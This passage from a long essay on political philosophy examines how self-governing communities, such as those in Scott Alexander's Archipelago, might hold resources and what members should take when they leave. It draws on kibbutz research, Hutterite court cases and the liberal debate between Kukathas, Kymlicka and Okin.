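The founding of the communities may do more for people's happiness than the right to leave them. The first settlers of the conservative island, for example, have all read its charter and chosen to live under it. Most Americans, by contrast, live in a state because they were born there or moved there for work, and nobody asked them what laws they wanted. The benefit of this initial choice fades as people change their minds and the founders become a minority.

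Alexander concludes that the Archipelago is a pure case to compare real societies with, but that it isn't a practical plan, mainly because there is no large frontier of empty land. He still wants the world to become somewhat more like it. For example, he thinks a Christian law school in Canada that forbids students to have sex before marriage should be accredited, since students who dislike the rule can choose from dozens of others. He also has high hopes for subcultures and online communities, which let people choose most of their company without moving.

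He accepts that the principle also allows white separatists to have their own communities. He expects readers to object that racial segregation in the United States was a disaster. He replies that the separation was never real, because white people controlled the government and took what they wanted from Black communities. Proper separation would need a legal right to be left alone, reparations or taxes on wealthier communities to make up for unequal starting points, and a strong central government to enforce it all.

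This is much more than a map and a free ship. It means that communities can't simply keep whatever their members already owned, so the size of the shares has to be fair as well. Alexander is also too confident that every Black person in the segregated South would have accepted this offer, since people who have built a country may want an equal place in it more than an island of their own. Elsewhere in the essay he guesses that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and campaigned against it, would have moved to a community of former slaves, but he admits in a later edit that Douglass might have refused or set strict conditions.

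### Who would run UniGov

A few years later, a LessWrong user attacked the essay in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*. (LessWrong is a forum where many of Alexander's readers discuss rationality and AI, and Slate Star Codex was his blog at the time.) The critic first argues that a utopia has to apply to our world, and that we can't learn anything about real politics from a story that needs a wizard and empty islands.

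The best replies in the comments defend the essay as a model. One commenter points out that no model transfers completely to the real world, and that a good one highlights something that helps people make decisions. A model of the atom can explain chemical reactions but be useless for describing how electricity flows through a wire. Another suggests asking whether a given decision moves us towards the Archipelago or away from it, and gives the secession of California or Texas as an example of a move towards it.

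The critic replies that compulsory training would make sense in a world where all dogs were seven feet tall, but we can't infer anything from that about the dogs we have. This is a fair warning, and the secession example illustrates it well. If Texas left the United States, it would be an independent community like the islands of the Archipelago, but it would lack their protections, because its residents wouldn't have chosen its charter and leaving it might become harder than it is now.

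The complaint about the wizard is weaker, though, if a superintelligence divides the resources, because an AI that could settle the Solar System might supply both the empty land and the ships.

The critic's worries about UniGov are harder to answer. The critic asks who would join and command its military, and who would choose its teachers and decide what they teach. Alexander describes residents who are happy to pay taxes to UniGov and proud to belong to the Archipelago, but he gives them no vote in UniGov or any other check on its power. The critic calls this taxation without representation. A superintelligent guarantor would raise the same questions, and residents would have even less chance of resisting it.

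The role-playing game provides a little evidence on this point. Around two dozen people took part, and their states included liberal democracies, tribes of cannibals, and a copy of Plato's Republic in a giant cave. Alexander had given himself absolute power, with an elected figurehead beside him. The game faded after about a year, partly because several important players left at once and partly because he had shaped its backstory more than some of the others liked. The stakes were low, since the players could lose only a hobby, but even a benevolent ruler of volunteers found it hard to leave the communities alone.

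The critic also predicts that communities would break up, because even strict people dislike strict rules when they break them themselves. Anyone facing punishment would leave and start a new island, until most communities had only one or two members. Yet the critic also argues that communities must be large to produce what their members need, and that people would put up with oppression to keep those goods. Both of these opposing pressures seem real, and their strength would depend on the technology. When a group needs thousands of workers to feed itself, people will put up with a lot before leaving. If machines can supply a household with everything it needs, many islands will quite likely have only one or two residents, and the communities that survive will be the ones whose members want each other's company.

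Members of the rationalist community, the loose network around LessWrong, have also tried the model on a very small scale. The idea was to split vaguely defined groups into smaller ones with clear standards, so that 100 people could try ten experiments instead of arguing about one. The organiser of one event asked people either to commit firmly to coming or to stay away. A few conscientious people stayed away because they couldn't promise to come, while a few who didn't care about the rule came anyway. Only a handful of people were involved, but the event shows how a charter can keep out people who take it seriously.

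Others in the network feared that more splitting would weaken a community already scattered over several cities and websites. They complained that friends had joined one secretive group and had hardly been in touch since. Supporters replied that the community was splitting anyway, so it was better to do it on purpose and to hold large events where the subgroups could meet. The Archipelago has no obvious equivalent of those events, apart from the capital. If its communities limit outside contact for a few generations, their people might have little in common besides a shared government.

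### Why close-knit communities are rare

If people value close communities, it's odd that free societies don't contain more of them. In *Liberalism Needs Community* (2025), published by Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends liberalism against the charge that it destroys communities. He replies to critics who want society to return to "strong gods", meaning binding loyalties such as religion and nation. He argues that people in a liberal society may follow any strong god they like, and join others who do the same, as long as no single god rules everyone.

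Alexander replied in *Should Strong Gods Bet on GDP?*, an essay the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as *Slightly contra Fukuyama on liberal communities* (2025). He calls Fukuyama's answer great in theory but doubts that it works in practice. The average person, he writes, has a church they don't attend and a political philosophy they use mostly for insulting people on Twitter. He estimates that, even on a broad definition, fewer than 10% of Americans belong to a tight-knit community with strong values. His best examples are ultra-Orthodox Jews and Mormons, whom he rates nine out of ten. Some ultra-Orthodox Jews, he adds, are nearly immune to mainstream culture because they speak Yiddish better than English.

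The estimate may be too low, because such communities are hard to see from outside. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Highlights From The Comments On Liberalism And Communities* (2025), a reader, Darwin, describes a club whose members fight with foam weapons. Darwin sees them several times a week for practice and games, has attended over a dozen of their weddings, and officiated at two. Darwin's colleagues probably know only that Darwin does some kind of sword fighting at weekends. A Mormon reader, in *Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, was also unconvinced by Alexander's thesis.

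A foam-fighting club is a real community, but unlike the religious district, it has little need for a share held by the group. Its members live among other people, work for outside employers and send their children to ordinary schools. They can enjoy each other's company without controlling territory or making rules for a whole town.

The title of Alexander's essay suggests that stronger communities are rare because of money. Land, schools and jobs inside the community are expensive, and more people could afford them in a richer society. If money is the main obstacle, a generous division of resources would produce many new communities. But wealth could have the opposite effect, because people who can buy childcare, insurance and entertainment depend less on their neighbours. Some obstacles have nothing to do with money. People who want to live as people did before smartphones could throw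 theirs away today at no cost, but most don't.

A simpler explanation is that most people don't want to live in such a community, or like the idea more than the obligations that come with it. Which explanation is correct matters a lot for the choice of holder. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people want a close-knit community and the other 9,000 would rather live in a large, mixed society. In the Archipelago, those 9,000 might well end up in the capital, which Alexander describes as an inoffensive, neutral option for people who don't want anywhere in particular. UniGov would then directly govern nine tenths of the population and police the communities of the remaining tenth, much like an ordinary state with some autonomous regions.

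This wouldn't be a disaster, since the 1,000 would still get their communities. But it would be strange to let only communities hold shares when most people don't feel they belong to one. A scheme could give communities title to the land they need and let everyone else hold shares individually.

### Whether a group can hold a right

Alexander assumes that a community can own an island and keep strangers out. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have rights of this kind or only individuals can. Much of the debate concerns indigenous peoples and other minorities inside existing states.

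Will Kymlicka defends some group rights. His 1995 book *Multicultural Citizenship* distinguishes external protections, which limit outsiders' power over a group, from internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. This is close to Levy's distinction between external and internal rules. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions that take away members' basic liberties.

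He supports the protections because a minority can lose its way of life without anyone breaking a rule. A richer and more numerous majority can outbid it for land and outvote it on the language of schools. Individual rights don't prevent this, just as individual shares don't save the language with 400 speakers.

Much of UniGov's work looks acceptable by this standard. Its bans on invasion and cross-border pollution are external protections, and so is the island's power to turn away newcomers. But the Archipelago also allows charters that forbid homosexuality or put an absolute monarch in charge, because people may leave. Kymlicka objects to restrictions on basic liberties even when people can leave. Whether outsiders may use force to remove such restrictions is a separate question.

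The distinction is hard to apply to resources because the same rule can both protect a group and restrict its members. Kymlicka gives the example of indigenous land that individuals may not sell. The rule keeps the land in the community but leaves members with less property to offer as security for a loan. He regards this as a real loss of freedom and a natural by-product of the protection. Similarly, the Archipelago's media rule keeps out foreign broadcasters but also restricts residents who want to listen to them.

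Chandran Kukathas rejects group rights in his 1992 article *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* One of his reasons is that groups form, merge and break up, partly in response to laws, so a law that grants rights to a group may help to create the group it was meant to recognise. Leaders and ordinary members of a group also often want different things, and rights given to the whole group may mostly strengthen the people who speak for it.

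Because he relies on members' freedom to join and leave, his view is sometimes more permissive towards communities than Kymlicka's. He holds that if adults choose to live under harsh rules, outsiders have no special right to stop them. But he also holds that a community that is losing its members has no claim to help to survive. Kymlicka would give a minority more protection against the outside world and less power over its own members.

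Kukathas's first point matters a great deal once shares are valuable. If the guarantor gives 1,000 units to every recognised community, people will start claiming to be separate communities. One language group might split by dialect to collect two shares. Allocating units in proportion to population removes that incentive, but then the community's claim comes from its members, each of whom accounts for one unit. That makes it much harder to explain why a member who leaves should lose the whole unit.

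Giving title to a community also raises the question of who the community is. Suppose its 1,000 members quarrel over doctrine and split into groups of 600 and 400, each of which considers itself the founders' true successor. The guarantor could give the 1,000 units to the majority, to whichever group is more faithful to the charter, or to both in proportion to their size. A similar dispute arose in Scotland after most of the Free Church merged with another church in 1900 and a small minority refused to join. In 1904 the House of Lords awarded all the church's property to the minority because it found that the majority had departed from the founding principles. The minority was far too small to use all the buildings, and the following year Parliament passed a law to divide the property between the two groups.

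A charter could avoid some of this trouble by stating what happens to the share if the community splits. It would also have to prevent a majority from changing that rule just before a split.

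## Deciding what a leaver takes along

A person who leaves a community on his own can't claim, as the Free Church minority did, to be the founders' true successor and take everything. At best he can ask for a part. What he gets depends on who has title to the resources, which also affects how the people who stay will treat him before he goes.

### Three rules of title

If the community owns everything, the 100 dissenters in the tenth community leave with nothing and, as in the Archipelago, the 900 who stay end up with about 1.11 units each. The gain grows as more people leave, and after 500 departures the rest would have 2 units each. When the shopkeeper asks to open after sunset on Saturdays, his neighbours therefore have a financial reason to refuse, which can influence them even if they aren't cruel and don't notice it.

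The same rule makes it harder for leavers to find a new home. If another community of 1,000 people takes in all 100 of them and they bring no units, its 1,000 units have to support 1,100 people, and each person's part drops from 1 unit to about 0.91.

With portable shares, the 100 leavers take 100 units. The 900 who stay have 900, and a community that admits the leavers ends up with 1,100 units for 1,100 people. Everybody still has one unit, so both communities can decide based only on whether they want these people as neighbours.

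Portable shares work less well once a community has built something that nobody can divide. Suppose the tenth community lies on a low coast and has put 600 of its 1,000 units into a sea wall, which nobody can divide and nobody inland wants to buy. The other 400 units are in things that people can carry away or sell. If 100 people leave with a full unit each, the 900 who stay have 300 movable units, or a third of a unit each instead of 0.4. If 400 people leave, they take everything movable, so the remaining 600 have nothing with which to maintain the wall, and the 401st leaver gets nothing. Even a happy member who hears that others plan to leave therefore has a reason to go first, much as depositors do when they fear their bank will fail.

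The community could stop this rush by paying each leaver only his part of the movable wealth, which is 0.4 units. After 400 departures, the 600 who stay would still have 240 movable units, or 0.4 each, so no one would gain by leaving early. But each leaver would lose 0.6 units, and a majority that wanted to keep people's shares could build more walls. A charter might let the majority commit at most half of each member's unit to such works and require the member's consent for anything more.

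Land that is easy to divide on a map can still be hard to take out of a community. According to P2P Foundation's *Village Commune*, peasants in these communes did so much of their ploughing and harvesting together that anyone who withdrew a plot would have faced nearly prohibitive costs in coordinating work with the rest. They were free to separate, but a plot was worth much less outside the commune than inside it.

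### How much each community gets

The guarantor also has to decide how many units each community gets, and whether to change the numbers when communities split or grow. Three simple rules give very different results for a community that starts with 1,000 people and 1,000 units:

| Rule | If it splits in two | If its population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all communities, recalculated when their number changes | The halves hold about 1,818 units together | It still holds 1,000 |
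| Division by headcount, repeated when populations change | The halves hold 1,000 together | It holds about 1,818 |
| Division by headcount, done once | The halves hold 1,000 together | It still holds 1,000 |

Both cases give 1,818 units because the arithmetic is the same. Eleven communities, or eleven thousand people, now share what ten communities, or ten thousand people, used to share. The community that split or grew gets two of the eleven parts, which are 909 units each.

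Equal shares per community reward splitting. When one community splits in two, the nine others drop from 1,000 units each to 909, so they would soon want to split as well. A community that broke into ten pieces while the others stayed whole would hold about 5,263 units. If every community kept splitting, there would eventually be 10,000 communities of one person with one unit each, which is a very wasteful way to arrive at individual shares. The rule also penalizes merging, since two communities that merge go from 2,000 units between them to 1,111.

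Repeated division by headcount also rewards growth, though less strongly. After a community's population doubles, each member has 0.91 units, so no one there is richer than before. But the newcomers get 909 units, and the other nine communities supply 818 of them. A community that wants more people, such as a faith that prizes large families, can therefore grow while outsiders provide nine tenths of the newcomers' shares. People who can copy themselves could ruin their neighbours this way, which is why Yudkowsky would divide resources only once.

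Still, repeated division has the attractive side effect of making every share portable without any special rule about leaving. A community that drives out 100 members loses their 100 units at the next count, wherever they have gone.

Russian peasant communes periodically redivided their land among households, and a family could lose strips as its neighbours' families grew. An early twentieth-century land reform let peasants claim private title, which protected a holding from later redivisions and allowed them to sell it or borrow against it. *Why Reforms Fail*, a study of all the communes in one province, starts from the puzzle that fewer peasants claimed title than its economic benefits would suggest. This is mildly reassuring to those who fear that portable shares would empty every community, but it's hard to tell how many of the peasants who didn't claim title valued the commune and how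 many couldn't farm without it.

Carson, in *Communal Property*, objects to treating such land as a collection of private holdings. He argues that if the commune's title was legitimate, carving out private plots was theft from the commune, and the villages that took the plots back after the revolution were only recovering their own property. This is a fair point about land that a village has held in common for longer than anyone can remember, and it would also apply to an indigenous people's ancestral land. It has much less force when a guarantor hands out new resources and gives a community 1,000 units because it has 1,000 members.

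Dividing by headcount only once removes the rewards for splitting and for growing at others' expense. But a community with a fixed share is still richer per head when fewer people have a claim on it. Casari and Lisciandra (2014), in *Gender Discrimination in Property Rights*, collected the inheritance rules that hundreds of peasant communities in the Italian Alps wrote for their common land between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries. Women gradually lost their rights to the commons. Under many of the rules, a woman who married a man from another village could no longer use the land or pass on a right to it. The communities were trying to protect insiders' wealth from newcomers, and they did so by taking rights from their own daughters. They excluded these women without expelling them, by redefining who counted as a member, and a guarantor that monitors only departures would miss this.

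### What held people in the kibbutz

Israeli kibbutzim come closest to a real-world test of combining community title with freedom to leave. A kibbutz is a voluntary community, averaging about 400 members, that traditionally pooled all income and divided it equally. The first dates from 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Anyone could move to a city in the same country, where people spoke the same language. But the kibbutz owned the houses, fields and factories, and its bylaws ruled out distributing property to members even if it dissolved. Members who left received only a modest sum.

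Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* (2007; published as an article in 2008) argues that making those who left a kibbutz forfeit their share of its property made equal sharing possible. He told Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* that a leaver can take their brain, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool".

His model has two stages. People join while young, before anyone knows what they will be able to earn, and each hands over some wealth, K. Later, half turn out to be high earners and half low earners, and anyone who leaves forfeits K. Suppose high earners make 12 and low earners make 4. The average is 8, so under equal sharing everyone gets 8 plus K. If K is 5, everyone gets 13, which is more than the 12 a high earner could make in the city, so nobody leaves. If K is 2, everyone gets only 10, and the high earners leave. In general, equal sharing holds if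 K is at least half the gap between high and low earnings, or 4 in this example.

A kibbutz with a K of 2 can still keep its high earners by paying them 12 each, which leaves 8 for each low earner. Low earners would have only 6 if they had never joined, from earnings of 4 and wealth of 2. The kibbutz therefore insures them for 2, the amount a high earner would forfeit by leaving. If the wealth were fully portable, a high earner could leave with 14, so the kibbutz would have to pay 14 to keep them, and each low earner would again have 6.

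In this model, then, the community can't promise its less fortunate members anything that a leaver can take. Supporters of portable shares can reply that the argument depends on large differences in earnings. If a superintelligence does most of the work and people live mainly on their shares, high earners give up little by staying, and a small forfeit would be enough to sustain the insurance. People could also agree to commit part of their unit to the insurance, like a premium, and keep the rest portable.

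The evidence on who left fits the model quite well. Linked census records cover 1,577 people who were aged 21 to 54 and living in a kibbutz in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them (about 22%) had left. Abramitzky found that having at least a high-school education raised the exit rate by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled ones over 9 points less likely. Once in the city, leavers earned more than similar people who had always lived there.

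Fewer people moved to the city from kibbutzim than from other rural areas. What members had to forfeit on leaving probably explains some of this, but the guaranteed living might too. Census records don't show whether those who stayed were content or trapped.

Kibbutzim also tried to limit members' education, the one valuable thing that leavers could take. For many years they discouraged members from getting even a high-school diploma, and they did not allow college. By the 1970s a member could study a subject that the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which a member could have used just as well after leaving for Tel Aviv. A community that owns everything except its members' skills can thus have a reason to keep those skills narrow.

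Despite the arithmetic of 1.11 units, kibbutzim rarely expelled anyone, because they needed workers and expelling a shirker usually meant expelling a whole family. They were much stricter about entry, because equal sharing attracted people with low earnings. Applicants from outside lived there for a trial period of a year or two before the members voted on them. The rarity of expulsions suggests that the temptation to drive people out is weak while a community lives mostly off its members' work, but it is little evidence about a community that lives off its share.

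Collective property can lose its value, as it did in many kibbutzim in the 1980s. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge apartments and improve dining halls and swimming pools, and high inflation made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government's programme against inflation raised interest rates sharply, and many kibbutzim were left with enormous debts. How much each one owed depended largely on timing and luck. Until then, kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulation ended this, and each had to rely on its own resources.

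Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim after this crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the probability that a kibbutz kept full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%, and lowered the probability that it ended up in the least equal of four categories from 57% to 36%. While all the kibbutzim still shared equally, the exit rate was 0.57 percentage points lower for each extra point on a four-point credit rating. By 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally.

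Socialist ideology mattered less than wealth. Taken separately, a wealth score accounted for 14% of the variation in equality and an ideology score for 6%. Ideology had no clear effect on exit rates. These results count against the view that shared conviction alone holds communities together.

But the two scores together accounted for only 17% of the variation, so most of it has other causes. Luck also doesn't fully explain the debts, because bad management could make a kibbutz lose both money and members. And a high-tech boom in the 1990s raised what skilled people could earn elsewhere. Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), adds that the census evidence covers only 1983 to 1995, a short part of the period the book covers, and that one should generalise from it carefully.

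Braude also stresses that insurance survived the reforms better than equality did. Most kibbutzim now let members keep some of their earnings and pool the rest as a safety net. A community can apparently help its weaker members a lot without holding on to everything its stronger members would like to take with them when they leave.

Requiring sacrifices from members may be another way to hold a community together. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, counted the sacrifices that 83 nineteenth-century American communes required, such as giving up alcohol or tobacco. Religious communes that required more tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. One explanation is that sacrifices reveal who is committed, and that people accept them more easily when religion gives them meaning. It's also possible that durable communes were confident enough to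 ask for more. If the first explanation is right, a religious community could use sacrifices to select committed members and would have less need to keep leavers' property, though a secular community might find this harder.

### The Hutterites in court

Hutterites are a Christian group whose members farm in colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States, and own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer*, two men sued for a part of their colony's assets after it expelled them for joining another church. The Supreme Court of Canada refused their claim in 1970. *Rights of Exit* (Green, 1998) describes the decision as upholding the group's religious autonomy. The majority of the judges accepted that members had agreed to give up any private claim to the property, and that farming in a Hutterite colony was part of the religion.

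Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. In his view, freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and a church can't make rules that deprive its members of that freedom. A Hutterite who stopped believing would lose his home, his work and everything he had helped to build, so in practice he could hardly stop being a Hutterite.

Pigeon has the better argument on whether the two men had a usable right of exit. The majority could reply that a colony is a single farm, and that paying everyone who leaves might force it to sell land the remaining members depend on. The same problem arose with the sea wall, and it is a better reason to pay leavers slowly than to pay them nothing. The majority's appeal to consent would also be weaker if resources were divided by headcount, since these two men would have added to the share the colony received.

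Green also cites John Locke's view that a landowner who had only tacitly consented to a government was free to join another if he gave up his land. This condition is less harsh than the Hutterites' because a landowner can usually sell his land before he leaves, while a Hutterite has nothing to sell.

Canadian courts have at least consistently applied the principle that leaves a departing member with nothing, and it also spares those who stay from tax on the colony's profits. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), an income tax dispute, the Court of Appeal followed *Hofer v. Hofer*. It held that the government could tax members of a colony only on the value of their subsistence, because they had no right to its profits, individually or collectively.

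In a later case, *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), a colony asked the courts to remove members it had expelled and to make them return its property. According to Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters*, Justice Charles Gonthier wrote for the majority that courts stay out of purely spiritual disputes but will act when property or civil rights are at stake. The colony lost because it had unfairly denied the members a chance to respond to the decision. The ruling gives members a right to a hearing, but a colony that holds a proper one can still send them away with nothing.

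According to the *Judgement of the Supreme Court of Canada*, Hutterites believe that a person who refuses to accept punishment has removed himself from the church rather than been expelled. If exit rules compensated only people whom a community had expelled, a Hutterite community could sincerely say that it had never expelled anyone.

American courts have been more reluctant to get involved. In 1994 a federal court declined to settle a property dispute between a colony and its members because doing so would have required an extensive inquiry into religious doctrine (Church Law & Tax, 1995). *Hosanna-Tabor Helps Resolve Hutterite Colony Dispute* describes a later South Dakota judge who, by contrast, wanted to dissolve a divided colony and distribute its assets equally among all the members, before the state's supreme court declined to decide who led the colony.

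A court that declines to intervene leaves the property with whoever already controls it, and the leaver gets nothing. If the court orders a dissolution instead, the leavers get their part but the community disappears. A fixed exit payment would avoid both outcomes. To calculate that a leaver is owed half a unit, a guarantor needs to know how many units and members the colony has, but doesn't have to judge Hutterite theology.

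### Wealth that is worthless outside

A right to take your assets along may be worth little if nobody else wants them. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) discuss this problem for what they call blockchain communities, self-governing groups that keep their records and agreements on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Members needn't live near each other, so they can leave without moving house, but Hope and Ludlow expect many of them to find leaving expensive.

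Hope and Ludlow imagine someone who has spent a lifetime in one community and holds all their savings in its currency, Community Coin. The community may let them leave with every coin, but the coins may buy nothing outside it. They have also paid taxes for decades on the understanding that the community would support them in retirement, but nothing guarantees a pension to someone who has left. If they run a business whose customers are all fellow members, the community might forbid those customers to deal with them after they leave. Hope and Ludlow call such arrangements golden handcuffs.

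Some assets are easier to take than others. A person who holds bitcoin and controls the keys can take it anywhere, and a community would find it very hard to stop them. But the community can require members to lock assets into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases them only under set conditions. It might want security against bad behaviour or collateral for a loan. These could be good reasons, but a community could also use them as an excuse for making people stay.

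Leavers may be unable to sell their voting tokens, because a community that wants each person to have one vote may tie the tokens to a fingerprint or some other personal identifier. Hope and Ludlow suggest that another community might treat a newcomer's old tokens as evidence of good citizenship and award the same value in its own tokens. Leavers might also sell the old community's ordinary currency to people hoping to join it. Neither would help much when a community is collapsing, since many people would want to sell and few would want to join.

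Hope and Ludlow don't settle whether there should be general rules against such contracts. People can avoid communities that have them, but some people are born into a community, some join under economic pressure, and some see the rules change after they join. A bad choice, they write, "should not be a life sentence in that community". They are firmer about people whom a community forces out, who might lose their livelihood as well as their membership. They suggest that other communities may expect the community that forced them out to pay compensation.

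When resources are divided, the simplest way to protect leavers is to define the exit payment in units of land, energy or computing power, which are useful everywhere. If the charter promised 1,000 Community Coins instead, the majority could devalue the payment by printing more coins the week before a group of dissenters left.

### Payments, delays and taxes

A guaranteed minimum payment is the most direct remedy. Suppose every leaver gets at least half a unit. When the 100 dissenters go, they take 50 units, and the 900 who stay have 950, or about 1.06 each. Driving people out is still profitable, but only half as much as before. The gain disappears only if each leaver gets a full unit.

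The guarantor could remove the gain without giving each leaver a full unit by collecting the other 50 units for a reserve, perhaps to supply land for new colonies. The 900 who stay would have 900 units, so they would have no reason to want anyone gone. Each leaver would still forfeit half a unit, which would preserve some of the forfeit that Abramitzky's model needs for insurance. In that model the forfeit works by making high earners stay, so it doesn't matter who would receive it if they left. But dissenters would still lose just as much by leaving, and a community would reasonably resent giving up half a unit to a distant reserve whenever somebody moved away to get married.

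Paying expelled members the same amount as those who leave is less elegant than paying them more, but harder to abuse. A higher payment would make a community hesitate to expel people. If it had to give each of them 1.2 units, expelling all 100 dissenters would leave the other members with about 0.98 units each. But a dissenter who already meant to leave would gain 0.2 units by getting himself expelled, and a community could avoid the higher payment by describing every expulsion as a departure, as the Hutterites sincerely do.

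Delayed payment helps when a community's wealth is tied up in sea walls and farms. In the coastal community, each leaver could take 0.4 units of movable wealth at once and receive the other 0.6 over twenty years. If 100 people leave, the 900 who stay owe 3 units a year, which they can probably manage. But if 400 leave, the remaining 600 owe 240 units in total, as much as all the movable wealth the community has left. Members who see such a debt coming would again want to leave before it falls on them. The scheme therefore needs a cap on what a community must pay in any one year, which means leavers would have to wait longer for full payment after an exodus.

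Waiting is hard on people who need their share to start again. If the 100 dissenters want to found their own colony, they arrive with 40 units and a promise of 60 more. The guarantor, or anybody with resources to spare, could advance them the 60 units and collect the instalments from the old community. The lender would also bear the risk that the old community can't pay, which seems right, since it can absorb the loss far more easily than a hundred people who have just left home.

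A community may also have a claim against the leaver. In his essay on the Archipelago, Scott Alexander considers parents who move to an island with excellent schools and high taxes, have their children educated there, and leave as soon as it's their turn to pay for other people's children. He imagines that UniGov would charge them extra tax in their new homes and pass it on to the old community. Since this could force someone to subsidise a community whose values they detest, he suggests that UniGov might keep the money instead, simply to discourage the practice.

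If the tax goes to the old community, good schools remain affordable even where many pupils leave. With such a tax, the kibbutzim might have permitted law degrees, since a lawyer who moved to Tel Aviv would have repaid the cost. If UniGov keeps the money, the tax still deters people from leaving, but the school gets nothing. A community could avoid most of the moral difficulty by charging only for what the leaver can use elsewhere, such as medical training, not for years of instruction in a faith he no longer holds.

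An exit tax is also the easiest of these devices to inflate. A community that wants to keep people could value its schooling at a whole unit and charge each leaver everything he owns. The charge would have to reflect what the training cost and shrink with every year the person then worked in the community. The charge and the other deductions together would also need a limit. For example, someone from the coastal community who owed 0.3 units for medical training would move with only 0.1 if the community took the whole charge from his first payment. If it took the charge from the later instalments, he would move with 0.4 and the community would wait a few years for the rest.

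## When a community oppresses some of its own members

Being able to leave with a full unit does little for someone who wants to stay. The guarantor could help such people more directly by changing the community's rules, for example by ordering the religious district to let the shopkeeper open on Saturdays. Since the early 1990s, political philosophers have argued about whether a liberal state may impose such changes on minorities within its borders. Nearly all of them agree that members must be free to leave, but they disagree about how much mistreatment is excusable when members have that freedom.

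### Minorities inside minorities

The usual case for protecting a minority is that a larger group can outvote it on things that matter deeply to its members, most of whom were born into it and can't easily change that. Green pointed out in 1994 that the same is true of minorities within the minority. If 1,000 people need protection because 9,000 others can outvote them, then 100 of those 1,000 may need protection from the other 900 for the same reason. These internal minorities may even be worse off. A gay man in a small immigrant church may face hostility from the church for being gay and from the wider society for being an immigrant. Green warned that a society that protects only its groups could turn into a collection of small tyrannies.

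Defenders of group autonomy may reply that a dissenter can leave a church for the society around it, while the church can't leave the society. Green objected that leaving a religion or culture is risky and painful, so being able to leave doesn't show that those who stayed did so willingly.

If Green is right, internal minorities have a claim against their own community, but that doesn't settle who may enforce it. If a man wrongly bullies his brother, that doesn't necessarily give everyone in the street a right to enter the house and stop him. Most of the later debate is about enforcement.

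### Kukathas on acquiescence

Chandran Kukathas is probably the best-known opponent of enforcing liberal rules inside groups. In his view, a community has authority over its members only because they go along with it and may leave when they no longer want to. They needn't have chosen the community, approved of its rules or thought much about the alternatives. The shopkeeper who grumbles every Saturday but keeps his shop closed has acquiesced, so the district has authority over him until he leaves.

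Kukathas thinks a state's authority is no greater than this, so the state has no special standing to correct other people's morals. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), published eleven years before Scott Alexander's essay on a similar theme, describes society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Kukathas wants the centre to do much less than UniGov does.

Kukathas also fears that a power strong enough to reform every community might abuse its strength. As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 people live in ten communities, each with a one-in-ten chance of oppressing 100 of its members. The expected number of victims is 100. A central power might prevent all of this oppression, but if there is a 1% chance that it will oppress all 10,000 people itself, the expected number of victims is again 100. If the chance is any higher, the comparison favors Kukathas's view. The victims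 of a central power would also have nowhere else to go.

The argument is weaker against a superintelligent guarantor than against an ordinary state, because the guarantor needs enormous power just to make every community let its members leave. Forbidding it to do more would give it fewer excuses to interfere but would not reduce that power.

Kukathas accepts consequences that most liberals find appalling. In *Cultural Toleration*, an essay from the 1990s, he grants that his view would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, refuse conventional medicine even to children, and punish people cruelly. Some liberals are more permissive than he is. In *A Varied Moral World*, Parekh mentions Michael Oakeshott and John Gray, who ask only for basic civility, which rules out murder, inciting hatred of outsiders and free-riding. Kukathas also requires that dissenters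 be able to leave, but he still asks much less of groups than Will Kymlicka does.

### Who is able to leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin answered in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. She had in mind girls who get less schooling than their brothers, marry early, and grow up learning that a woman's place is to serve and obey.

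Imagine a brother and sister in a strict rural community. He stays at school until he is 18 and learns a trade and the majority's language. She leaves school at 12 to help at home, marries a man her parents chose when she is 16, and has three children by the time she is 22. If she left now, she would have no way to earn a living and might lose her children. She has also heard since infancy that good women don't leave. Both siblings have the same formal right of exit, but he could use it far more easily.

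This inequality can also affect how much influence each of them has at home. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) explains that the philosophers borrowed the idea of exit from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described exit and voice as two ways people can respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. The community has to take the brother's complaints seriously because he might leave, but it can safely ignore his sister's. So a right of exit that men can use more easily than women may give men more say over the rules.

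Portable shares would solve part of this problem, since the sister would have a unit to live on, though she might still need schooling, information and a safe way out. But they wouldn't answer Okin's other objection, that many women don't want to leave and should not have to. Suppose a devout woman objects only to the rule that lets her husband divorce her but doesn't let her divorce him. She would have to give up her home, most of her relatives, and perhaps her faith to escape that one rule. Her husband keeps all of these and is treated fairly as well.

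I think this is the strongest argument against relying on exit alone, but it's hard to say how far it should extend. If every community has to meet liberal standards on marriage, schooling and property, all ten communities live under one law on those subjects, which brings back aggregation where many of them most want to differ. Anyone defending an intermediate position would need to specify which injustices are bad enough to justify a common rule.

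Okin had worried that immigrant families restrict their daughters, citing Laurie Olsen's study of a California high school. In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev (2001) notes that almost all the young immigrant women in the same study said they would be less strict with their own daughters. He takes this as evidence that an open society can overturn long-established patriarchy within a generation or two, though he grants that the change comes too late for the young women in the study.

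He is more worried about conservative religious groups that have their own schools, camps and social life, because these shield families from the surrounding society. The Archipelago's rule on media would shield every community far more than these do, and the next generation of daughters might never encounter the influences that changed Olsen's students.

### Kukathas's answer

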